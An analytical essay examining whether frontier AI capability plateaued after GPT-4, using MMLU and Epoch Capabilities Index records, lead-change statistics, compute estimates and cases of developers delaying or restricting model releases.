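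In April 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, made the case for a plateau in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. He plotted OpenAI's MMLU scores and found a huge jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, another from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and then very little improvement in the 13 months up to the latest GPT-4 Turbo. He called this tentative evidence. He also raised the objection that a score in the high 80s has little room to rise, and guessed that the practical ceiling might be 95%.

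To get around this, Marcus turned to Connections, a *New York Times* word puzzle that models still played far worse than good human players. Again he found a big improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 and a modest one from GPT-4 to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. He added that five to seven recent models were about as good as GPT-4 and none was decisively better.

A month earlier, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) had been delighted by much the same group of models in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*. In four weeks, four companies had released models that he judged to be near or above GPT-4: Google's Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus and Inflection-2.5. On the day Opus came out, he had called it the first model in more than 12 months to beat GPT-4 consistently, while noting that the scores were Anthropic's own (*The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*). He also gave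 weight to how the models felt to use. Judged by MMLU alone, the four would not have been in the same class, since Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 81.9%.

Marcus and Willison largely agree about the facts. Willison counted the developers that had reached GPT-4's level, while Marcus asked how far anyone had surpassed it. The number of developers at that level can grow quickly even if none of them gets far beyond it.

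Later in 2024, commenters on the forum LessWrong offered an explanation for both the crowd of models near GPT-4 and the flat record. In their account, the crowd consisted of latecomers. Many companies could by then train a model of GPT-4's size on rented chips, and a company that started late could use research that had appeared since OpenAI trained GPT-4, so its model would come out slightly better at a similar size. The record was flat because the leaders were still preparing much larger models, which needed far more hardware, and nobody had finished one yet. Others in the same discussion asked whether the leading companies were holding back their best models.

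### Anthropic's reluctance to push the frontier

Anthropic had given a specific reason to suspect that it might aim for a tie. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published the month GPT-4 was released, Anthropic wrote that it generally kept its capabilities research private because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only once the gap with the best public models had narrowed.

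These statements concern publication and one past release, and they contain no promise to stay level with competitors. In an August 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that safety research needs models at or near the frontier. He said that if staying there became too expensive, Anthropic could work with less advanced models, but he doubted that it would learn enough from them. The alternative he described was to find a way to stay at the frontier and accept the trade-offs.

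An early investor and others who had spoken to Amodei said they had come away believing something stronger: that Anthropic would not release a model better than its competitors' best. By one account, Anthropic employees later replied that the company had never explicitly committed to this. Commenters who looked for a public promise found only hints.

A policy of this kind should produce a near-tie with GPT-4. It is an unusual version of aiming at the leader's score, because the developer wants to match the leader without passing it. But Anthropic advertised Opus as setting a new standard in reasoning, mathematics and coding, and argued in its launch announcement that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI development. A company would be very unlikely to make these claims if it wanted to appear only to have matched GPT-4.

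The scores don't fit a deliberate tie either. In Anthropic's table, Opus led GPT-4 by 0.1 points on HellaSwag and 0.4 on MMLU, but by 3.7 on BIG-Bench Hard, 14.7 on GPQA Diamond and 17.9 on HumanEval. If Anthropic had stopped improving Opus once it was level with GPT-4 or slightly ahead, the margins should have been small on all of these benchmarks. Anthropic could have held back only on MMLU, but it would have had little reason to, since developers watched HumanEval at least as closely.

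The same figures fit poorly with a capability plateau. GPQA Diamond was a new, harder benchmark, and the score of 50.4% left plenty of room for improvement. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain that score, because GPQA came out in November 2023 and the public web data in Opus's training ended that August. GPT-4-1106 had also scored much higher than the original GPT-4 on MATH and HumanEval, although different prompts may account for part of the gains. Results on benchmarks other than MMLU already showed in spring 2024 that the best models were still getting better at mathematics, science and code.

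MMLU's limited room for higher scores explains only part of the flat year. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, the capability gain that raised scores from GPT-3.5's 70% to GPT-4's 86.4% would raise the next model's only to about 95%, so the same improvement would look about half as large. But the best plain MMLU score rose by just 0.4 points, which corresponds to about 3% of that capability gain. MMLU measures broad factual knowledge with some reasoning, so any improvements developers had made since GPT-4 were mainly in other abilities.

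### Training compute

If the LessWrong explanation is right, the models near GPT-4 should have used about as much training compute as GPT-4, or less, and nobody should have released a much larger one. This could be tested with evidence other than benchmark scores. Epoch AI has published estimates of training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations.

| Model | Estimate (10²⁵ FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
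|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 | Hardware details and benchmark scores |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 | Hardware and training time |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 | Benchmark scores |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 | Benchmark scores |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 | Training cost and the rental price of chips |
| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 | Inflection's own statements, adjusted upward |

Opus scored about the same as GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that it used slightly less compute. This matches what the LessWrong commenters expected, but counting it as evidence for their view would be circular, because the compute estimate comes from Opus's scores. Epoch AI took models whose compute it knew and fitted a curve relating compute to score for each benchmark. It then found the compute that matched Opus's score on each curve and took the median. Any model that scores about as well as GPT-4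 will get a GPT-4-sized estimate from this method, however much compute its developer used.

The method is also imprecise. When Epoch AI tried it on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% range went up to a factor of 5. A fivefold error in either direction would put Opus's compute anywhere from 0.3 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI adds that Opus's compute is known to be similar to GPT-4's, but doesn't explain how this is known.

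Mistral Large and Inflection-2.5 are better evidence because their compute estimates rest mostly on other information. Both seem to have used about half as much compute as GPT-4, and Willison put both in GPT-4's class. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, though OpenAI had never published GPT-4's total. Epoch AI raised its estimate for Inflection-2.5 slightly because the model outperformed Inflection-2, for which Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These two cases support the idea that newer methods let later developers match GPT-4 with less compute.

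Gemini Ultra is the strongest evidence for a plateau. Google apparently used more compute than OpenAI, 2.4 times as much by Epoch AI's estimate, and got a lower score with plain prompts. Some LessWrong commenters thought the true figure was twice that. But a 2.4-fold increase is small. By the commenters' rule of thumb, each new GPT version number had taken about a hundredfold increase in compute, so a factor of 2.4 is about a fifth of a step on a logarithmic scale. A difference in the quality of data or methods could easily cancel it out.

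Marcus suspected that GPT-4 Turbo was a failed attempt at GPT-5. If he was right, OpenAI had tried to build a much better model and barely improved on GPT-4, which would be strong evidence of a plateau. The compute estimate can't settle this, because it is also based on benchmark scores. But according to Willison's price list, OpenAI charged $10 per million words or word fragments of input for GPT-4 Turbo, compared with $30 for the original GPT-4. A company can charge little for a model that is expensive to run, but the price cut suggests OpenAI was more likely trying to make GPT-4 cheaper to run than building a much larger model.

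The LessWrong commenters estimated that a model with ten times GPT-4's compute would need around 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta had trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, at about twice GPT-4's compute, on 16,000. xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, is the only model in Epoch AI's list with a high-precision compute estimate above ten times GPT-4's. In early 2024, then, no released model had used enough compute to test whether another large increase in scale would improve capabilities, and a flat record score couldn't rule that out.

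### What happened next

The MMLU record began rising again within weeks of Marcus's post. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and reported a score of 88.7%, using chain of thought and no example questions. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* lists its score in the same format as 88.3%, compared with 86.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and 85.7% for Opus. With plain 5-shot prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.7%, which is 2.3 points above GPT-4's old record and well beyond what chance would explain.

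Scores rose faster on other benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Opus by 9 points on GPQA Diamond and 11 on MATH. On Anthropic's internal test of fixing and extending real software, it solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Opus. Sonnet was also faster and cheaper to run.

By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 93% on MMLU, according to Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5. It gave about half as many wrong answers as GPT-4, on a test that has some errors of its own. The comparison also uses time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Given the release dates, the time horizon doubled about every six months in both periods.

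So there was no lasting plateau at GPT-4's level, and no measurement ceiling in the high 80s. Marcus was right that models hadn't yet reached MMLU's ceiling, but wrong to take the flat stretch as a sign that progress was running out. A weaker version of his view, that progress slowed in the first year and sped up later, is harder to refute, because comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 gives only the average rate over more than two years. The gains in mathematics and coding during that first year make a general pause unlikely, but they don't rule out slower progress in the kind of knowledge that MMLU tests.

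Willison's reading has held up well, since many companies reached GPT-4's level and then passed it. The LessWrong commenters were right that the flat stretch fell between generations, but the best score began to rise before anyone released a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. Amodei has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, while in 2023 he had accepted $100 million as roughly the right order of magnitude for models such as GPT-4. o3 gained much of its ability from training to reason at length before answering. Better methods seem to have mattered more, at least at first, than the larger models the commenters were waiting for.

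The later rise doesn't show that anyone had been aiming at GPT-4's score. A developer that was holding back in March 2024 could have released something better by June, but so could one that had spent those months improving its methods. The scores near GPT-4's also don't bunch just above 86.4%, as they should if developers had been aiming at it. The closest 5-shot scores that spring were 86.8% for Opus, 86.1% for an unfinished version of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, and 85.9% for an updated Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two of the three are below GPT-4's, but three scores are too few to prove much, and chance could explain each one's difference from GPT-4's. To show that a company had deliberately stopped near GPT-4's level, one would need to know what it had trained by early 2024 and chosen not to release.

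## How often the lead changes, and by how much

A handful of MMLU scores near GPT-4's is too few to show whether developers tend to stop just above the leader, but the Epoch Capabilities Index covers many more releases. Epoch AI used it to track which model led from GPT-4's release in March 2023 through June 2026. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at 98 days, followed by o1-mini with 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 84. The median lead since GPT-4 has lasted about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 lead changes since Opus took over, but Epoch AI's count of 17 new leaders includes Opus.

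Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in. Epoch AI's scores from September 1, 2026 give the following sequence of records.

| Model | Developer | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | Feb 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | Apr 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 | 1.1 |
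| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Jun 2024 | 130.0 | fixed | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | 6.6 |
| o1 | OpenAI | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 2.0 |
| o3 | OpenAI | Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 | 0.5 |
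| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.2 |
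| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.8 |

Two of the models have no interval because Epoch AI uses them to fix the scale. The 17 margins, calculated from the unrounded scores, have a mean of 2.1 points and a median of 2.0. Four are below 1 point.

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete. At that rate, the average winning margin corresponds to tasks about a third longer than the previous leader could complete, and Fable 5's margin to tasks about a tenth longer.

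The Decoder concludes that jumps now come faster but are smaller than those of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. It is right that those models made bigger jumps. The two biggest margins in the table belong to o1-mini and o1, and in an older fit that went back further, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about 7 points. But jumps haven't simply been getting smaller, because the 11 margins since o1 average 1.8 points, compared with 1.0 for the four between GPT-4 and o1-mini.

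### Fast growth in small steps

The record has risen quickly throughout this period of short leads. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025, trying 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet. The lines fit best when they met in April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards.

The 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier period and 13 to 18 for the later one, so the evidence for a speed-up is fairly good. The date of the speed-up is much less certain and could be anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times, and two lines did better than one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on the penalty for extra complexity. It didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve, so progress may have sped up gradually.

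In its September analysis, Epoch AI grouped the models by type instead. The best models without long reasoning improved by 6 points a year, and the best reasoning models by 14. Both analyses show the best score rising about twice as fast in the recent period. The record showed no sign of slowing up to June 2026 either, rising 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Fable 5, or about 15 points a year.

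Small margins are what one should expect when the lead changes this often:

average winning margin = growth per year × average years between lead changes

Between Claude 3 Opus and Fable 5, the lead changed 16 times in 831 days, or once every 52 days. With the best score rising 15 points a year, each new leader should beat the previous one by an average of 15 × 52/365, or 2.1 points. The actual average was 2.2. At the same growth rate, the average margin would be 0.3 points if the lead changed weekly and 15 if it changed yearly. A small average margin can't show that developers aim at the leader's score, because the formula holds whatever they intend.

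Based on Epoch AI's slopes, a gain of 2.1 ECI points would raise a score of 50% to about 61% on ARC-AGI and 54% on WeirdML. The same gain would raise an ARC-AGI record of 95% to only about 97%.

A margin can also be small because the previous leader was unusually good. At its release, GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models. Fable 5 came out 47 days later and beat it by only 0.8 points, but was still 0.5 points above the line.

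The frequency of lead changes also helps in judging how long a flat stretch has to be before it is unusual. If lead changes came at random, on average once every 52 days, about one lead in five would last at least 84 days, about 3% would last at least six months, and about one in a thousand would last as long as GPT-4's. Three months without a new record would therefore be unremarkable. Six months would be even more surprising than a 3% chance, because real leads have been more regular than random timing would produce.

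On September 1, Fable 5 had held the top score for 84 days, although Anthropic had suspended access to it for part of that time after a US government directive. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5 had come out in July and scored 1.4 and 0.9 points lower. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then set a new record, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. In late August, the unchanged record and the two strong models just below it could easily have been mistaken for the start of a plateau.

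### Beating a rival and beating oneself

OpenAI set 12 of the 17 records, and in eight of the 17 lead changes a developer overtook its own model. Comparing those eight with the rest gives a simple check on whether developers aim at rivals' scores. If they do, they should beat rivals by less than they beat their own earlier models.

The nine wins over a rival had an average margin of 2.1 points, as did the eight wins over a developer's own model. Each group includes one of the two very large jumps, o1-mini and o1. Without those jumps, both averages are 1.6 points.

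With so few wins, this check could miss a moderate difference. It also can't detect a developer that holds back ability and releases it in instalments, because that would make its wins over its own models small too. But the check weakens the idea that narrow wins come mainly from developers stopping just ahead of each other. Two of the four margins below 1 point belong to o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, which beat the ordinary versions of the same models.

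Anthropic won the other two, with Opus over GPT-4 and Fable 5 over GPT-5.5 Pro. Its only other record, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, beat the previous best by 1.2 points. All three margins are among the eight smallest, which fits early accounts that Anthropic didn't want to get ahead of its competitors. But three margins picked at random would all be among the eight smallest about 8% of the time, and this pattern stands out only after looking at the results. The two smallest margins are also too small to be sure that Anthropic was ahead.

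### How fragile a narrow lead is

Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro have swapped first place twice since Fable 5's release, both times because of revised scores. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159* covered OpenAI's record in the spring. In June, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken first place by one point. A later fit, used in Epoch AI's analysis of how long each leader lasted, put GPT-5.5 Pro back in front. By September, Fable 5 was ahead again.

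| Version of the index | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | Fable 5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | 159 | – | – |
| June 2026 | 160 | 161 | 1 |
| Later refit | 161.29 | 161.00 | −0.29 |
| September 1, 2026 | 161.71 | 162.48 | 0.77 |

GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose by almost 3 points over these versions of the index, which is more than most winning margins. Epoch AI estimates all the models and benchmarks together, so a new result for one model can shift the scores of others. Both scores in a margin should therefore come from the same version.

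Refits have also changed the list of record holders. In the version that Epoch AI used to count 17 leaders, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.7, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9. Anthropic and OpenAI released the last two on the same day, and the count reaches 17 only if it includes both. In the September version, Opus 4.6 scores 0.1 points below GPT-5.2 Pro and drops off the list. Fable 5 has joined the list, so the total is still 17.

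The ordinary version of GPT-5.2 moved in the other direction, from trailing Gemini 3 Pro by 2.0 points in the data behind Epoch AI's April 2024 break to leading it by 0.3 points in the September data.

The uncertainty around each score is larger than most of these changes. In September, the 90% intervals for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro extended about 3 points either way. If the errors in the two scores were independent, a lead would have to be about 5 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level. The real threshold is probably lower because the two scores share some of their errors, but a lead of 0.8 points is still much too small to show which model is more capable.

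Only o1-mini and o1 have intervals entirely above those of the models they overtook (Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a fixed score instead of an interval). Overlapping intervals make many of the other lead changes doubtful, though they don't prove that two models are equal. Epoch AI treats any increase as a new lead and acknowledges that several leads would be somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

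The overall growth is far more certain than the individual steps. GPT-5.2 Pro's interval ends at 157.2 and GPT-5.5 Pro's starts at 159.0, although OpenAI released the two models less than five months apart. A forecaster can be confident that the best score rose during the winter of 2025–26 without knowing which company led in a given week.

Other indexes can change just as quickly. On September 3, 2026, Willison (2026) quoted figures from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis showing GPT-6 Astra five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the firm's Intelligence Index. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the two models as tied for first.

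### Looking for bunching at the record

A direct test of whether developers aim at the leader's score would subtract the record on the day before each model's release from that model's score. A positive difference means that the model took the lead. If developers train until they are just ahead, or hold back models that fall just short, unusually many differences should be slightly above zero and unusually few slightly below. Otherwise, the number of releases should change smoothly across zero.

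Epoch AI has analyzed the lead by counting days and fitting trends, but its analyses don't include this test. Raman and colleagues asked a related question about the Arena ratings and found no clear sign that developers matched the best rival in each category.

The September ECI scores allow a rough version of the test. The table below covers every release after GPT-4 that beat the existing record or came within 3 points of it. When a developer released several models on the same day, only the best one counts.

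| Score compared with the previous record | Releases |
|---|---|
| 2 to 3 points below | 5 |
| 1 to 2 points below | 7 |
| 0 to 1 point below | 7 |
| 0 to 1 point above | 4 |
| 1 to 2 points above | 5 |
| 2 to 3 points above | 5 |
| More than 3 points above | 3 |

The scores show no sign of bunching just above the record. Four models landed within a point above it and seven within a point below. If developers were aiming at the leader's score, more models should land just above the record than just below. However, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than half the time if both sides were equally likely.

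The result depends on how you count different versions of a model. If every version counts, seven releases score within a point above the record and seven within a point below. Within half a point, six are above and only two below, which looks like bunching. But three of those six are GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released each of them on the same day as a Pro version that beat the old record by at least 2 points, so it clearly hadn't stopped at a narrow lead.

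Epoch AI has partly fixed this problem. According to Aigazine, the index now uses each model's best result across settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, instead of scoring each setting separately. But Pro, mini and Codex versions still have their own scores. Taking the best result also favours models that Epoch AI or others have tested in many settings, because those models have more chances of a lucky score.

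The small number of releases is a more serious limit. With 11 models within a point of the record, at least nine would have to score above it for the bunching to be significant at the 5% level. Even if such models had a three in four chance of scoring above the record, the test would detect bunching less than half the time.

Errors in the scores also make the pattern harder to see. If every developer beat the record by exactly 0.3 points and the measured difference had a standard error of 1.5, only about 58% of the models would appear to be above the record. Refits also move some models from one side of the record to the other after their release, as happened to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

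Developers also can't see their model's exact ECI score before release, and for most of this period the index didn't exist. A company that wanted a narrow win would more likely have aimed at a well-known coding or mathematics benchmark. That could make scores cluster just above the record on that benchmark, with almost no effect on an average of more than 50 benchmarks. The ECI test can count against the idea that companies limit their models' overall ability to just above the leader's, but it provides little evidence about whether they aim at a single benchmark.

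Individual benchmarks with fixed questions would be better to study. Their scores don't change when someone tests another model, and together they would provide hundreds of comparisons. The analyst would have to use the record score that developers could see at the time, keep the prompting method the same, and account for margins shrinking as scores approach the measurement ceiling. Results for the same model on several benchmarks would not count as independent evidence, because one good model can break many records at once.

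Missing models would still be a problem. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for an ECI score and concentrates on models that might be at the frontier. A model that falls short of the lead may therefore be less likely to get a score than one that takes it. Developers can also leave out unflattering results, though Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

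The most important models missing from public scores are those that developers never release. A gap in scores just below the record could mean that developers trained their models a little longer to get ahead, or that they abandoned the ones that fell short. The record would influence developers in both cases, but it would change how capable their best models were only in the first. Public scores alone can't distinguish the two.

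## Unreleased models and the timing of releases

A model enters the record when its developer releases it, which may be months after training. The public record on any date therefore reflects the best models of some earlier date. Whether this can flatten the record depends on how the delay changes.

Suppose the best models improve by 15 ECI points a year, about the recent rate, and each one comes out four months after its developer finishes it. The public record is then always 5 points too low, but it still rises by 15 points a year. The record slows down only while the delay is getting longer:

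growth of the record = growth of the best models × (1 − growth of the delay per unit of time)

If the delay grows from two months to five over a year, the record rises by 11.25 points instead of 15. For the record to stay flat for six months while ability keeps growing, the delay has to grow by six months. When developers shorten the delay again, the record rises faster than ability does, which can look like a sudden acceleration.

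The formula treats developers as a group. If only one of them holds back, the others can still raise the record. Holding back flattens the record only if all the leading developers do it at once, or if the one holding back is so far ahead that nobody else can beat its last release.

### How long developers have waited

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card, and released it about seven months later. GPT-4 beat the old MMLU record by a wide margin, so the public record in early 2023 was well below what OpenAI could do. OpenAI kept refining GPT-4 during those months, so the August version may have been somewhat weaker than the released one.

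Whether an analyst uses announcement or release dates can change where a flat stretch appears and how long it lasts. Epoch AI lists o3 as announced on December 20, 2024, and released 117 days later, on April 16, 2025. Counting o3 from its announcement would raise the record at the end of 2024 from o1's 142.7 to 147.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would never have led. The record would then have stayed flat for more than five months, until o3-pro came out in June 2025. With release dates, the record rises during that spring.

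| Model | Earlier date | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3 | Announcement, December 20, 2024 | April 16, 2025 | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, February 24, 2026 | June 9, 2026 (Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class) | 105 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | Latest training data, July 2026 | July 24, 2026 | Less than a month |

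These gaps start from different events, so they don't show whether delays are getting longer or shorter. OpenAI must have trained o3 before announcing it, for example, so the true delay was longer than 117 days. There is even less public evidence about most unreleased models. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased but gives it no ECI score.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5

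Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 and topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) mentions speculation that US developers hold back trained models to release when a competitor advances. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, considers the sequence of releases consistent with such a strategy but adds that no public evidence confirms it.

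K3 gave Anthropic little reason to release a model held in reserve, because K3 never led the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) lists scores of 61 for Opus 5, 60 for Fable 5, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 57 for K3 and 56 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5 replaced Fable 5, another Anthropic model, at the top.

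Anthropic did have a narrower reason to respond, because K3 had slightly outscored Opus 4.8, the next model down in Anthropic's range, at about half the cost per task. But Opus 5 cost more per task than Opus 4.8 and more than twice as much as K3, so it did not compete with K3 on price. It did match Fable 5 at 26% less per task.

The timing is also less striking than it looks. K3 was the last of the four launches in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), after Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. If new leaders appeared at random every 52 days on average, as they have on the ECI, the chance of one appearing in the eight days after any given launch would be about 14%. Among ten notable launches, the chance that a new leader follows at least one of them that quickly is almost 80%, and people will talk about that case rather than the others.

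Anthropic couldn't have trained and tested Opus 5 in eight days, so it must have had a strong unreleased model when K3 came out. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported on July 17 that Anthropic was already building the model. But any developer that tests its models before release will often have an unreleased one. A developer that finishes a model every two months and tests each one for a month has an unreleased model half the time, even if it never delays a launch for strategic reasons. An unreleased model is a strategic reserve only if it is ready for release and the developer holds it back until a rival does well.

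### What would confirm a reserve

Training dates would help, because they limit how long a finished model can have waited for release. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a document for the EU market, puts the latest data collection for Opus 5 in July 2026, so the final version can have waited about three weeks at most. This is good evidence that Anthropic had not finished Opus 5 long before releasing it.

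It is weaker evidence against a reserve of nearly finished models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives the model's knowledge cutoff as May. Anthropic's staff used earlier snapshots extensively before the release, and the company ran its tests of AI research ability on an earlier snapshot that it considered representative of the final model. If that snapshot was nearly as good and existed by June, Anthropic may have had some freedom to choose the launch date.

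Dated internal scores would show whether a developer's best model was already above the public record. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI from internal benchmark results, which gives Opus 5 a score of 162.1 and Claude Mythos 5 161.3. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) reports that Anthropic hadn't made Mythos 5 publicly available and instead sold Fable 5, a scaled-down version that posed a smaller cybersecurity risk. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are effectively tied, since the 95% intervals extend at least 4 points either way. So in July 2026, the strongest Anthropic model known to be held back was no better overall than the one Anthropic had just released.

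The comparison looks different on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos 5 produced 132 complete exploits, Opus 5 produced 99, and Opus 4.8 produced 2. A model that a developer restricts because of one dangerous skill can be well ahead on tests of that skill without raising the best score on a general index.

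Staff can disclose delays that outsiders never see. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed releasing the first Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and wary of starting a race. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, quotes him as writing that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published in thezvi, quotes his broader claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

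Such statements are evidence that stronger models existed, but they come from someone with an interest in making the company look responsible. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check the dates. It trusts Anthropic's stock market prospectus more, because a false statement there carries legal risk. The most convincing evidence of a strategic reserve would be a launch plan, written in advance, that tied the release date to a rival's score.

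### Restricting a model because of what it can do

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case of a developer holding back a model. Anthropic first gave its own staff an early version on February 24, 2026. In testing, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April, Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic chose this restriction, which its formal safety policy didn't require.

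*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for such a choice that is unrelated to rivals' scores. In its game-theory model, a developer decides when defenders and attackers get access to a new AI model. Defenders have to find a software flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch to the flaw. Releasing the model to everyone helps both sides, but attackers still have fewer steps to complete. Withholding it from everyone leaves both sides with the previous generation of models. Giving it to defenders first lets them patch flaws before attackers have the same help.

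The developer then weighs this benefit against what it loses by delaying public release. Landolt and colleagues find that early access for defenders is the best policy across their range of assumptions. The result depends on estimates of AI ability from a panel of language models, so it is weak evidence about how long a delay should last. But Mozilla did use Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public could use the model.

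The restriction appears on a chart of Anthropic's released models as a slow stretch followed by a jump. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores, Anthropic's best released model improved by 2.7 points in the 16 weeks from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, then by another 2.7 in the 12 days before Fable 5 came out. The chart of overall records has no such slow stretch, because OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March and GPT-5.5 Pro in April. If OpenAI had held back its models over the same months, the record would have stalled even though at least one company had a stronger model.

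### Legal limits

US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after it released them. According to a notice that Willison quotes, Anthropic suspended access on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1.

A chart of record scores doesn't show this withdrawal, because Fable 5 keeps its record for the 19 days when customers couldn't use it. A chart of the best *available* model would have dropped slightly during that time, to GPT-5.5 Pro's score. If the controls had come a week earlier, Fable 5 would not have been released in June, and the old record would have stood for about three more weeks.

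Government testing can delay releases more regularly. Semafor reported that the US government was asking developers to hold back powerful models for a month while it checked them for national security risks. If every leading developer began complying at the same time, the record would stay flat for about an extra month. It would then rise at its old rate but remain about 1.25 ECI points below where it would otherwise have been. The extra flat period would occur only once, when the policy began.

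### A model that never comes out

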